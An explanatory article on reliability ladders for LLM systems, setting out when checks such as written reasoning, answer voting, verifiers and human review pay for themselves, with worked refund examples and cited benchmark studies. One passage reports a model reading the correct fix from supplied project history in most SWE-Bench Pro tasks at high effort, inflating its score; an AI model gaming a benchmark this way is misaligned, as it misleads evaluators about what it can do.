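# Reliability ladders for LLM systems: matching verification effort to the cost of being wrong

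## What a reliability ladder is and when a check pays for itself

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, such as an answer, a summary, computer code, or an instruction to another program. Companies build systems around these models to answer customers, read invoices and look up records, and increasingly to take actions such as issuing refunds. The models make mistakes even when nobody is trying to trick them. A system may misread a date, apply last year's price list, or answer a question correctly on Monday and get it wrong on Tuesday.

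The operator of an LLM system can add checks, which are steps that make wrong outputs rarer or stop them before they take effect. A reliability ladder is a set of checks ordered from least to most effort, and a system uses more of them as its errors become more harmful. A chatbot that suggests films probably needs none, while a program that moves money may need several, the last being approval by a person.

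Three common checks make errors less frequent. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before its answer because it was prompted or trained to. Self-consistency means sampling several answers from one model and returning the most common. Grounding ties an answer to something outside the model, such as a document, a database or the result of running code.

Three more kinds of check stop errors that the model has already made. A verifier is a model or program that scores a finished answer or each step towards it. A policy check tests a proposed output or action against a rule fixed in advance, such as that no refund may exceed the price the customer paid. Human approval means that a person reviews the output and accepts or rejects it. The line between making errors rarer and stopping them is a little blurred, since a verifier that picks the best of ten drafts makes errors rarer.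 The distinction matters for the arithmetic because a check that stops outputs has both a catch rate, the share of wrong outputs it stops, and a false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs it stops by mistake.

The phrase "reliability ladder" has no settled meaning. The consultancy Thoughtworks uses it for six layers of a software stack, from the definitions of business terms to the final result, each of which can fail separately. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) describes a ladder of product maturity for the industry association MLCommons, which rises from "research grade" through levels such as "capable" and "secure" to "reliable" at the top. Neither ladder ranks checks by cost, but both could be used alongside one that does. Thoughtworks' layers show where a check might go, and a maturity level shows how much a buyer already knows about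 the product.

### Right on average and right every time

Developers usually report a model's accuracy, meaning the share of test questions it answers correctly on one try. Somebody who runs the same task thousands of times a week also needs to know whether a system that got it right today will get it right tomorrow, and whether it will still do so when the customer words the request differently.

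Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. They asked each model every question six times, then computed both its accuracy on one try and a much stricter figure, the chance that it gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

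The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. When every try had to succeed, they averaged 86%, with the best at 92.4% and the fifth at 80.5%. This stricter measure also widened small gaps between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

Much of this is multiplication. If each try failed independently 3% of the time, a model would pass all sixteen only about 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because their failures cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. That split is probably the study's most useful number for choosing a check, because asking the same model again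 can help only with questions it sometimes gets right.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had answered incorrectly, so the 86% does not estimate how often these models make mistakes in everyday use. A person at the top of a ladder makes mistakes too. On the original questions in the final set, a single person working without tools was right 91% of the time, even though the researchers had already removed every question that two or more of their four human testers missed.

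Something similar happens with agents, models that act through tools such as a booking system. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over the 24 months to mid-2026, running each model five times on every task in two sets of tests. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but a combined score for consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and the ability to tell successes from failures rose only a little. The researchers score the harm from failures separately because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. In their simulated customer-service desk, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, although the newest models broke the rules much less often.

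In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that high-stakes unattended work needs accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop being a problem. That seems reasonable, but it is hard to apply to a particular task. Film suggestions do not need 99.9% accuracy. A desk that sends $20,000 transfers with that accuracy would still lose an average of $20 per transfer if it could not recover any mistaken payments. Whether $20 is too much depends on what it would cost to reduce the loss.

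### What one error costs

The cost of an error is the expected loss, in money or harm, when somebody acts on a wrong output. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) use a related measure, the "price of error", the amount an organisation would pay to avoid one mistake. They suggest it exceeds $100 for medical note-taking and is perhaps $1 for search on a shopping site. The figure depends on how severe the error is, whether anyone can undo it, how likely someone is to notice it later, and how many cases the system handles.

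The severity of a mistake has little to do with how big it looks. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that software that reads financial documents is usually scored by counting wrong characters or words. Such a score gives a wrong letter in a paragraph of prose about as much weight as a lost minus sign, or 1,250.00 misread as 12,500.00. An operator who tracks only the overall error rate will therefore miss severity, which matters most when choosing checks, and may do better to keep separate rates for amounts, account numbers and free text.

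Zellinger and Thomson show how to roughly estimate the severity of an error when no figure is available. For medical diagnosis, they start from malpractice suits, assuming an average payout of $500,000, one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error behind two thirds of suits, and one wrong diagnosis in every hundred. The chance that an error leads to a suit is then about 1 in 1,500, so the expected payout is $333 per error. This is the cost to the hospital. It includes harm to the patient only where that harm leads to a payout, so it is almost certainly far too low as an estimate of the total loss. The method is still useful if whoever applies it first decides whose losses to count.

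Errors do more damage when nobody can undo them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how often such errors could arise. In a sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface, only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic's own model classified the actions and judged each one in isolation, so it would miss a series of harmless-looking steps that together do lasting damage. Nearly half the sample was software engineering, where programmers are used to rolling back their changes, so irreversible actions may be more common in other fields.

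People most easily forget to account for later discovery of an error, because it happens outside the system. Thoughtworks describes a healthcare platform on which a clinical reviewer asked for hospital readmission rates among heart-failure patients on one type of insurance plan. The agent returned a plausible number, but it had included patients on a different type of plan, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes and started the period a year too early. The automatic test of final results missed all three mistakes because the query had run and the output looked plausible. The reviewer happened to notice them. If the figure had gone into a report, it might have stayed there for years. A crash, by contrast, is obvious, and somebody usually fixes it the same day. If people find an error in time with probability r and spend K fixing it, and the error otherwise does its full damage S, its expected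 cost is r·K + (1−r)·S, where r is low for errors that look right.

The number of cases multiplies the total loss from errors without changing the loss from each one. Kim, Gu and colleagues note that over a million queries, 99.9% reliability means 1,000 failures, while 99.999% means 10. Volume also determines whether a check is worth building, because the expense of building it is spread over every case. One misunderstanding can also affect thousands of cases before anybody looks, so the losses arrive together. A business that can absorb a hundred small losses over a year may not survive them in one afternoon, and an average doesn't show this risk.

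### The rule

Suppose a system gives a wrong output in a fraction p of cases, and each wrong output causes a loss of L when somebody acts on it. With no check, the average loss per case is p·L.

Now add a check that costs c per case. It has catch rate d and false alarm rate f, and each false alarm costs H, perhaps because a member of staff has to release a perfectly good reply. The operator pays c every time. Wrong outputs that slip past the check cost p·(1−d)·L on average, and false alarms add (1−p)·f·H. The check pays for itself when the total with it is smaller than the loss without it:

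p·L > c + p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·f·H

Taking p·(1−d)·L from both sides leaves the basic rule:

**p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·H**

The left side is the loss that the check prevents. The right side is the cost of preventing it, including the good work that the check holds up. The rule assumes that an error costs nothing further once it is stopped. In practice, someone often has to redo the work. If that costs R, then L − R replaces L, and the break-even cost of an error rises by R.

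Factories have used a simpler version of this rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out when a manufacturer should inspect incoming parts, assuming that inspection finds every defect (d = 1) and never rejects a good part (f = 0). The rule then becomes p > c/L, which means the manufacturer should inspect every part if the defect rate is higher than the cost of inspection divided by the cost of a defect, and otherwise inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of Deming's examples. A television maker tested every integrated circuit at $0.30 each, although only 15 in 100,000 were bad and a bad one cost only $30 to repair later. The break-even defect rate was 1%, so testing wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 per 60-circuit set. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500.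 The break-even rate was 0.05% and the actual error rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction made sense.

The all-or-nothing answer holds only while the error rate is stable, so Deming's inspectors still sampled enough parts to know that the supplier's process had not drifted. Papadakis, who supervised quality systems in manufacturing, analysed several factory cases and found that practice followed the criterion and that full inspection saved money where the criterion called for it. Deming hoped firms would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of Papadakis's cases this never happened. An LLM system's error rate is, if anything, less stable than a parts factory's, because its operator may change the model, the prompt or the documents it draws on from week to week.

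A check that lowers the error rate from p₀ to p₁ pays for itself when (p₀ − p₁)·L > c. Such a check doesn't block any answers, so the rule needs no separate term for false alarms, and p₁ already includes any right answers the check turns into wrong ones. Zellinger and Thomson compared models that reason at length with models that answer directly on difficult mathematics questions, and found that the reasoning models were more economical once a mistake cost more than one cent. When they priced each minute of waiting at $10, that threshold rose to $10. Their models date from 2025 and prices are lower today, but the size of the increase shows why c should include people's time as well as the computing bill.

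### A customer-service assistant

In an example with invented figures, an assistant handles requests for an online business and gets 4% of them wrong. The business is considering two checks. One is a second model that reads each output for $0.02, catches half of the errors, and stops 5% of correct outputs, at a cost of $1 per false alarm. The other is a human reviewer who costs $3 per case, catches 80% of the errors, and has the same false alarm rate and cost per false alarm.

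For the second model, the left side of the rule is 0.04 × 0.5 × L = 0.02L and the right side is $0.02 + 0.96 × 0.05 × $1 = $0.068, so the check pays for itself once an error costs more than $3.40. For the reviewer, the left side is 0.032L and the right side is $3.048, so review pays for itself once an error costs more than about $95.

The assistant does three kinds of work. It drafts replies, where an error costs $2 because the customer writes in again. It issues refunds, where an error costs $60 on average. A typical mistaken refund is $100, and half the time someone notices and recovers the money for $20 of staff time. The assistant can also set up large transfers, where a mistake costs $20,000 and no one recovers the money.

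| Task | Cost of an error | Gain or loss per case, second model | Gain or loss per case, human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted reply | $2 | −$0.03 | −$2.98 |
| Refund | $60 | +$1.13 | −$1.13 |
| Large transfer | $20,000 | +$399.93 | +$636.95 |

So the business should send the drafted reply unchecked, have the second model check the refund, and have a person check the transfer. The human reviewer is worth paying for once an error costs more than $95, but if the business can have only one of the two checks, the second model is the better buy until an error costs about $248. The reviewer costs $2.98 more per case, and the additional errors the reviewer catches have to save at least that much. Whether the business should use both checks on transfers depends on how many errors both would miss, which can't be worked out from their separate catch rates.

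False alarms make up most of the second model's cost. Out of 10,000 cases, 400 are wrong, and the second model stops 200 of them. It also stops 480 of the 9,600 correct ones, so staff will find nothing wrong with about 70% of the cases it stops. If a false alarm cost $10 instead of $1, say because a customer with a valid claim waits two days and complains, the threshold for the second model would rise from $3.40 to $25. When errors are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can cost more than the check itself.

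Checks are also worth less when the assistant makes fewer errors. If the error rate is 0.4% instead of 4%, the second model pays for itself only when an error costs more than roughly $35, and the reviewer only when it costs more than about $950. The automatic check would still be worthwhile for the refund, but it would save a net five cents per case instead of $1.13. Setup costs also make a check harder to justify. If the second model costs $10,000 to set up and test, it must check nearly 9,000 refunds at the original error rate to earn that back, and a small shop may never have that many.

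### Finding the numbers

Operators are more likely to guess the error rate than any other input, and guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to look, so the catch rate depends on the time spent. Suppose a defect takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, the best choice is not to check at all. The best checking time is a little under a minute per draft at a 1% error rate and about twelve minutes at 10%, and in both cases about 0.85% of drafts still end up wrong. As long as the error rate stays above that threshold, a better model makes the work faster but does not reduce the share of drafts that end up wrong. This result depends on a particular assumption about how people find mistakes, and Lijo shows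 that it holds only roughly under others.

In the same model, a reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times lower than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including the time lost to escaped defects, as long as errors are common enough for even that reviewer to check something. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is loses only seven minutes. Lijo then tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When it knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it tended to check everything or nothing and switched near the break-even point, much as Deming's rule prescribes. When it believed the error rate was ten times lower than it was, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The test used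 a single AI model that was given explicit costs, so it does not show how a tired person would behave.

Measuring a low error rate takes many audits. If a run of audits finds no errors, we can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below roughly three divided by the number of audits. In the customer-service example, the second model stops being worth its cost on refunds once the error rate falls below 0.23%. To show that the assistant had reached that level, the business would need to audit about 1,300 refunds in a row without finding an error.

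The catch rate, d, has to count only errors that are both noticed and corrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food-assistance programme, assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among those flags, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. With the flagging rate lowered to 60%, reviewing AI flags alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and lowering the reviewers' success rate to 60% instead gave the same number. A business that measures only how well its software spots errors is measuring one of the two factors in d. There are also some kinds of error that the software cannot detect, and in the simulation even a perfect flagging rate does nothing about those.

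Reviewers have a false alarm rate too. Lonkar recommends that firms record how often a reviewer changes a correct output, along with the errors the reviewer corrects or accepts. An unnecessary change can be worse than the rule allows for, because the case may then go out wrong and cost L instead of H.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking often decides whether a tool is worth having, more than how often the tool errs. If a person can confirm an output much faster than they could produce it, as when software copies fields from a form, the tool is worth having even if somebody reviews every case, but not if checking means thinking the whole case through again. In the example, the $3 reviewer glances at an order history and clicks. If the same reviewer had to reconstruct the dispute at a cost of $30, review would pay for itself only once an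 error cost about $940.

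## Reasoning in writing before answering

Having the model write out its reasoning before answering is usually the easiest check to add. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by processing the question and everything it has written so far. A model that answers immediately can use only the processing behind a few tokens, whereas writing out its reasoning first lets it do more processing and use each step as input for the next.

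Suppose a customer returns two $80 jackets bought at 15% off, and the shop deducts $6 for postage. Once the model has written that two jackets cost $160 and that 15% off leaves $136, it only has to subtract $6 to get the refund. Without those written steps, it has to do all three operations at once. But if it gets the second step wrong, it also uses the wrong figure in the third.

### From a prompt to a paid setting

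Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, and in the same year Kojima and colleagues showed that the words "Let's think step by step" could get a model to reason this way. Developers have since trained models to reason without such a prompt, often in a hidden passage before the visible answer, and customers pay for the hidden tokens too. Many developers now offer an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium, high and max, that controls how much the model reasons.

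The same effort label can mean different things in different models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of implementing effort levels. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in their instructions, Qwen3 cuts off reasoning when it reaches a budget, and Kimi K3's developers penalised it in training for exceeding a token budget. None of these methods guarantees that a higher setting will do better on a particular case.

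Defaults also differ. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), when a request to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 specifies neither effort nor thinking, effort is set to high and the model decides how much to think. An operator who has never changed these settings may already be paying for a lot of reasoning.

### What the old prompt still adds

In a June 2025 Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the 2022 prompt on eight models. They asked 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, repeating each one 25 times per condition. In one condition they told the model to think step by step, and in another they told it to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking.

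Among the five models without built-in reasoning, average gains ranged from 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5. The three reasoning models changed less: OpenAI's o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. The prompt also made their responses take 20% to 80% longer. These models reason even without the prompt, so their results show that it adds little to reasoning they already do, but are little evidence about the value of reasoning itself.

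Results were worse when a question counted only if the model got it right all 25 times. By that measure, the prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 13.1 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 17.2, even though Gemini 1.5 Pro has no built-in reasoning and the prompt generally raised average scores for such models. Written reasoning varies from one try to the next, so it can sometimes help a model answer a hard question and occasionally make it miss an easy one. This variation also affects what an operator gains by sampling several answers.

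Even a three-point gain may be worth the cost. The prompt added 10 to 20 seconds per answer for the reasoning models. Sun and colleagues price waiting time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, so the delay costs 9 to 19 cents. Ignoring the charge for extra tokens, the prompt would be worth using with o4-mini if an error cost more than about $3 to $6. If nobody is waiting, the threshold is much lower.

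### The trouble with published gains

Researchers measure what reasoning adds by comparing it with a direct answer, but models often reason even when asked to answer directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this. They measured the gains from reasoning against two baselines. For the requested baseline, they asked the model for its final answer without any working. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

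The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode switched off. On 398 competition mathematics questions, chain of thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one. Asked for the answer alone, it had written more than 16 tokens on 79% of the questions. If long answers score about as well as chain-of-thought answers and short ones about as well as forced answers, a model with a share w of long answers should show this gain over the requested baseline:

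gain over requested ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced

For Qwen4-Max, that is 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. So the baseline already included most of the missing gain.

A small published gain can therefore mean that reasoning doesn't help, or that the model was already reasoning in the baseline. Across 29 open-weight models, switching the baseline changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. On the mathematics questions, the well-known claim that larger models gain more from chain of thought held in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline, but in only four under the forced one. The correction by w failed on a fourth set of questions, where many answers were long names and length no longer indicated reasoning.

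The right baseline depends on the operator's system. An operator whose system lets the model reply freely should expect a gain of about 2.7 points from adding the prompt. A system that accepts only a single label, such as "approve" or "reject", resembles the forced baseline, and its operator may be giving up much more accuracy than published figures suggest. The researchers recommend testing a model under the instructions it will run with. Such testing matters more now that leading developers no longer let customers switch reasoning off in their flagship models.

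Benchmarks can overstate the gains from higher effort. In SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks, the project history supplied with a task could contain the correct fix. Sun and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. At least part of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from looking up the answer more often.

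### Where more effort pays

*To CoT or not to CoT?*, which combines a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found that writing out reasoning before answering produced large gains in mathematics and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

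Current models show much the same pattern. When Kelly and colleagues raised Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its score on simple mathematical and symbolic questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on their sixteen-out-of-sixteen measure. The model almost always got at least one of the sixteen right at either setting, so the extra effort mostly made it more consistent on questions it could already answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no thinking and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort was enough for 78% of that improvement.

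Thinking before answering also helps models track the state of a chess game. In *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 48.3% of questions about chess positions wrongly without thinking and 0.3% wrongly with it. *HalluWorld* capped visible answers at 256 tokens, so the version without thinking had little room to reason in its answer. The baseline is therefore closer to preventing the model from reasoning in writing than to asking it not to.

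A model can derive the answer to an arithmetic problem from the premises in the question, but it can't derive a fact such as a river's name that way. Reasoning may still help it recall something it learned in training. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on trivia questions and found that thinking raised its accuracy from about 52% to 56%.

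Extra effort does even less for vision. The same increase in effort that raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42.4 points in mathematics raised it by only 3.1 points on simple visual questions. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2026) introduces a harder test called ActiveVision, with 85 items such as counting the loops in a tangle of rope. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting increased its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, or seven more items, at nearly a hundred times the cost per item. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became no more accurate at 31 times the cost. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. GPT-5.5 without reasoning did no better with the picture than without it, which suggests that the useful information never reached the reasoning.

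Longer reasoning isn't a sign of a better model either. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a test of interactive visual puzzles, raising the reasoning effort helped only some models. Across ten models at medium effort, those that wrote more reasoning tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.75). The weaker models spent almost as long on easy puzzles as on hard ones.

More reasoning barely improves a model's forecasts of how a long piece of work will turn out. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 502 choices between two directions an agent could have taken in software and research projects, and asked models to pick the one that later worked out better. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning effort lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2. Both models reasoned longest on the choices where the deciding evidence appeared only after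 further work, and got those wrong most often.

### Paying for effort nobody needed

Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a "credence good", an economist's term for something whose value the buyer can't judge even after using it. A user who gets a correct answer can't tell whether a cheaper setting would have produced it too. Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort settings and found that, on tasks a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on software repairs, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task, partly because the agent took about twice as many steps and reread its growing history at each one.

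The rule for checks that lower the error rate can also be used to decide when higher effort is worth the added cost. Suppose it also added $0.97 to each case in the customer-service example. On refunds, where 4% of outputs are wrong and each error costs $60, higher effort would have to eliminate about 40% of the errors to break even. On $20,000 transfers, it would only have to prevent one error in 20,000 cases. The real charge would probably be much smaller, because a refund request involves far less text than a software repair.

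Turning reasoning off can raise the total cost of a task. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna made an average of 21.5 calls on tasks that took 5.4 calls at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much. The highest setting is also not always the most accurate. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. Each task ran only once per setting, and a follow-up with four runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. These results don't show that the extra effort did harm, but they are a reason not to assume that maximum effort is safest.

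### When reasoning overturns a correct answer

The trivia results are better evidence of harm. Thinking corrected Qwen3-8B's answers on 11.7% of the questions but turned right answers into wrong ones on 7.5%, so the model lost about one in seven of the answers it had right without thinking. Wang and colleagues found similar losses in models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning behind the lost answers often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", followed by a switch to another name or an unsupported association.

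Small average gains can hide losses of this kind in other tasks. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asks trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Extended thinking raised the overall scores of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points, but GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics. Each category has only five questions, so one or two of them could account for the drop.

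Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they asked models to predict events such as the spread of fire or flooding in a simple simulated world. Thinking raised the error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 19.7% to 24.0% and that of Opus 4.6 from 20.1% to 25.2%. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to generate a plausible but false intermediate state. Chess also requires looking ahead, but thinking helped the same two models overall in that task. An operator therefore can't safely infer the effect from the type of task and has to count both the answers that reasoning corrects and the correct answers it changes to wrong ones.

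Sound reasoning also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which models, mostly small ones, made mistakes while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. A human reader or automated verifier who checked only the steps would miss these errors.

### What longer reasoning cannot supply

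Reasoning in writing uses only the model's training and the text it has been given, so it adds no new evidence about the world. This hardly matters when the model only needs to work out a calculation, but if the answer depends on a fact that it never learned or that has changed since training, it can only guess, however long it reasons.

When a question has no known answer, the right response is to say so, and longer reasoning can make this less likely. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models correctly recognised that a question had no determinate answer 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, but only 62.1% when they were told to reason the most. On comparable questions that did have an answer, the length of reasoning made almost no difference. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about invented terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" and found that reasoning models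 often explained them more readily than smaller general-purpose models did.

The effect of reasoning isn't uniform. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 about records of computer sessions that didn't contain the answer. At low, medium and extra-high effort, the model was worse at reporting that the answer was missing than it was with no reasoning, but at high effort it was better. The effort setting is therefore a poor way to get a model to report that it can't find an answer.

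An assistant working from last year's price list will calculate a refund from the wrong price at every effort setting, even if its arithmetic is correct. The operator would do better to spend money on giving it the current list than on a higher effort setting.

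## Sampling several answers and taking the most common one

Self-consistency asks one model the same question several times, with enough randomness in token selection for the reasoning to vary. It then extracts the final answer from each response, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most common answer.

In the previous section's example of two returned jackets, the correct refund is $130. If one of five samples omits the discount and gets $154, another omits the postage and gets $136, and the other three get $130, the vote returns $130. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and pointed out that it needs answers from a fixed set, so that a program can tell whether two of them match. It can therefore be used for refund amounts or yes-or-no decisions, but not for drafts of an email to a customer unless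 something else can judge whether the drafts agree in substance.

### How voting changes the odds

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each sample independently gives the right one with probability p. For an odd number of samples n, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are right. With five samples and p = 0.7, the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With p = 0.4, the same sum comes to about 32%. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, and more samples push further in the same direction.

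An operator can't use a model's overall accuracy as p in this formula, because p differs from question to question. A model that is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest has 70% accuracy, but voting doesn't improve it. If p is 0.7 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, five samples raise average accuracy only from 55% to about 58%, because the loss on the second half mostly offsets the gain on the first. Voting is also very unlikely to help with questions that models in Kelly and colleagues' tests got wrong on every try.

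Voting is more accurate when the wrong answers are spread across many values, because the right answer needs only more votes than any single wrong answer, not a majority. Suppose a sample is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong amounts, each with a 10% chance. The right amount can win with two votes out of five if the other three samples all differ. With ties broken at random, the vote is right about 60% of the time, compared with 32% when every wrong sample gives the same amount. How much voting helps therefore depends on both how often the model errs and how often its errors coincide.

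### Gains in 2022 and on newer models

In the original experiments, Wang, Wei and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and compared the most common answer with a single reasoned answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%, a gain of 17.9 points in both cases. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, started at 4.1% and gained only 3.2 points. The researchers suggested starting with five or ten samples, which gave most of the benefit.

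Newer models have much less to gain on problems of this kind. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. A single answer was right 98% of the time. Three samples raised that to 99.2%, and fifteen raised it to 99.6% while using about 15 times as many tokens as a single answer. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

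These figures come from very few questions. Loo ran Flash-Lite on 250 rows, so its gain on HotpotQA amounts to one question. Loo also acknowledges that both benchmarks were nearly too easy for the models, which left little room for any method to show a benefit. Instead of counting answers, the test had a second model read the samples and pick the most consistent one. That second model may be why Flash-Lite got slightly worse on MATH-500 beyond 15 samples.

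Even a small gain in accuracy can be worth the money when errors are expensive. If one answer costs one cent and cost is proportional to the number of samples, going from one sample to three on MATH-500 adds two cents and reduces the error rate by 1.2 points, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than $1.67. Going from three to fifteen adds twelve cents and reduces the error rate by another 0.4 points, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $30. The $30 threshold is very rough because 0.4 points is at most two questions.

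Voting still helps a lot on problems that current models find hard. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reasoning models on recent competition problems. Voting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 58.9% to 76.0% on a February 2026 mathematics contest and from 33.8% to 50.0% on a set of olympiad-level science problems. The first three quarters of the science gain took about 45,000 tokens per problem, but nearly all of it took 2.5 million.

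### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Voting works best when wrong answers scatter, so it matters whether reasoning makes them scatter more or less. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't settle this, because the two usually also differ in training and size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning the user can switch on and off without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. The study collected 74,944 answers, eight per question on five benchmarks, from eight model set-ups. Half the answers came from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, each with reasoning on and off.

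Althoubi measures how far errors coincide with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same question are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the different wrong answers

Suppose five of eight refund calculations are wrong, four giving $154 and one giving $136. The index is then (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. It would be 1 if all five gave the same amount and 0 if they all differed.

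Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), with a median rise of 0.133. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the index rose from 0.141 to 0.263 on AIME, a mathematics contest, and from 0.650 to 0.771 on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond. This might be because a model that reasons makes fewer errors, and the remaining ones are on harder questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions. Several of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, so the main evidence is that the index rose every time.

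Even so, voting on MATH-500 removed almost exactly a quarter of the errors both for the four reasoning set-ups and for the other four. It added fewer points on average for the reasoning set-ups (1.1, against 3.5) because they had far fewer errors left to correct.

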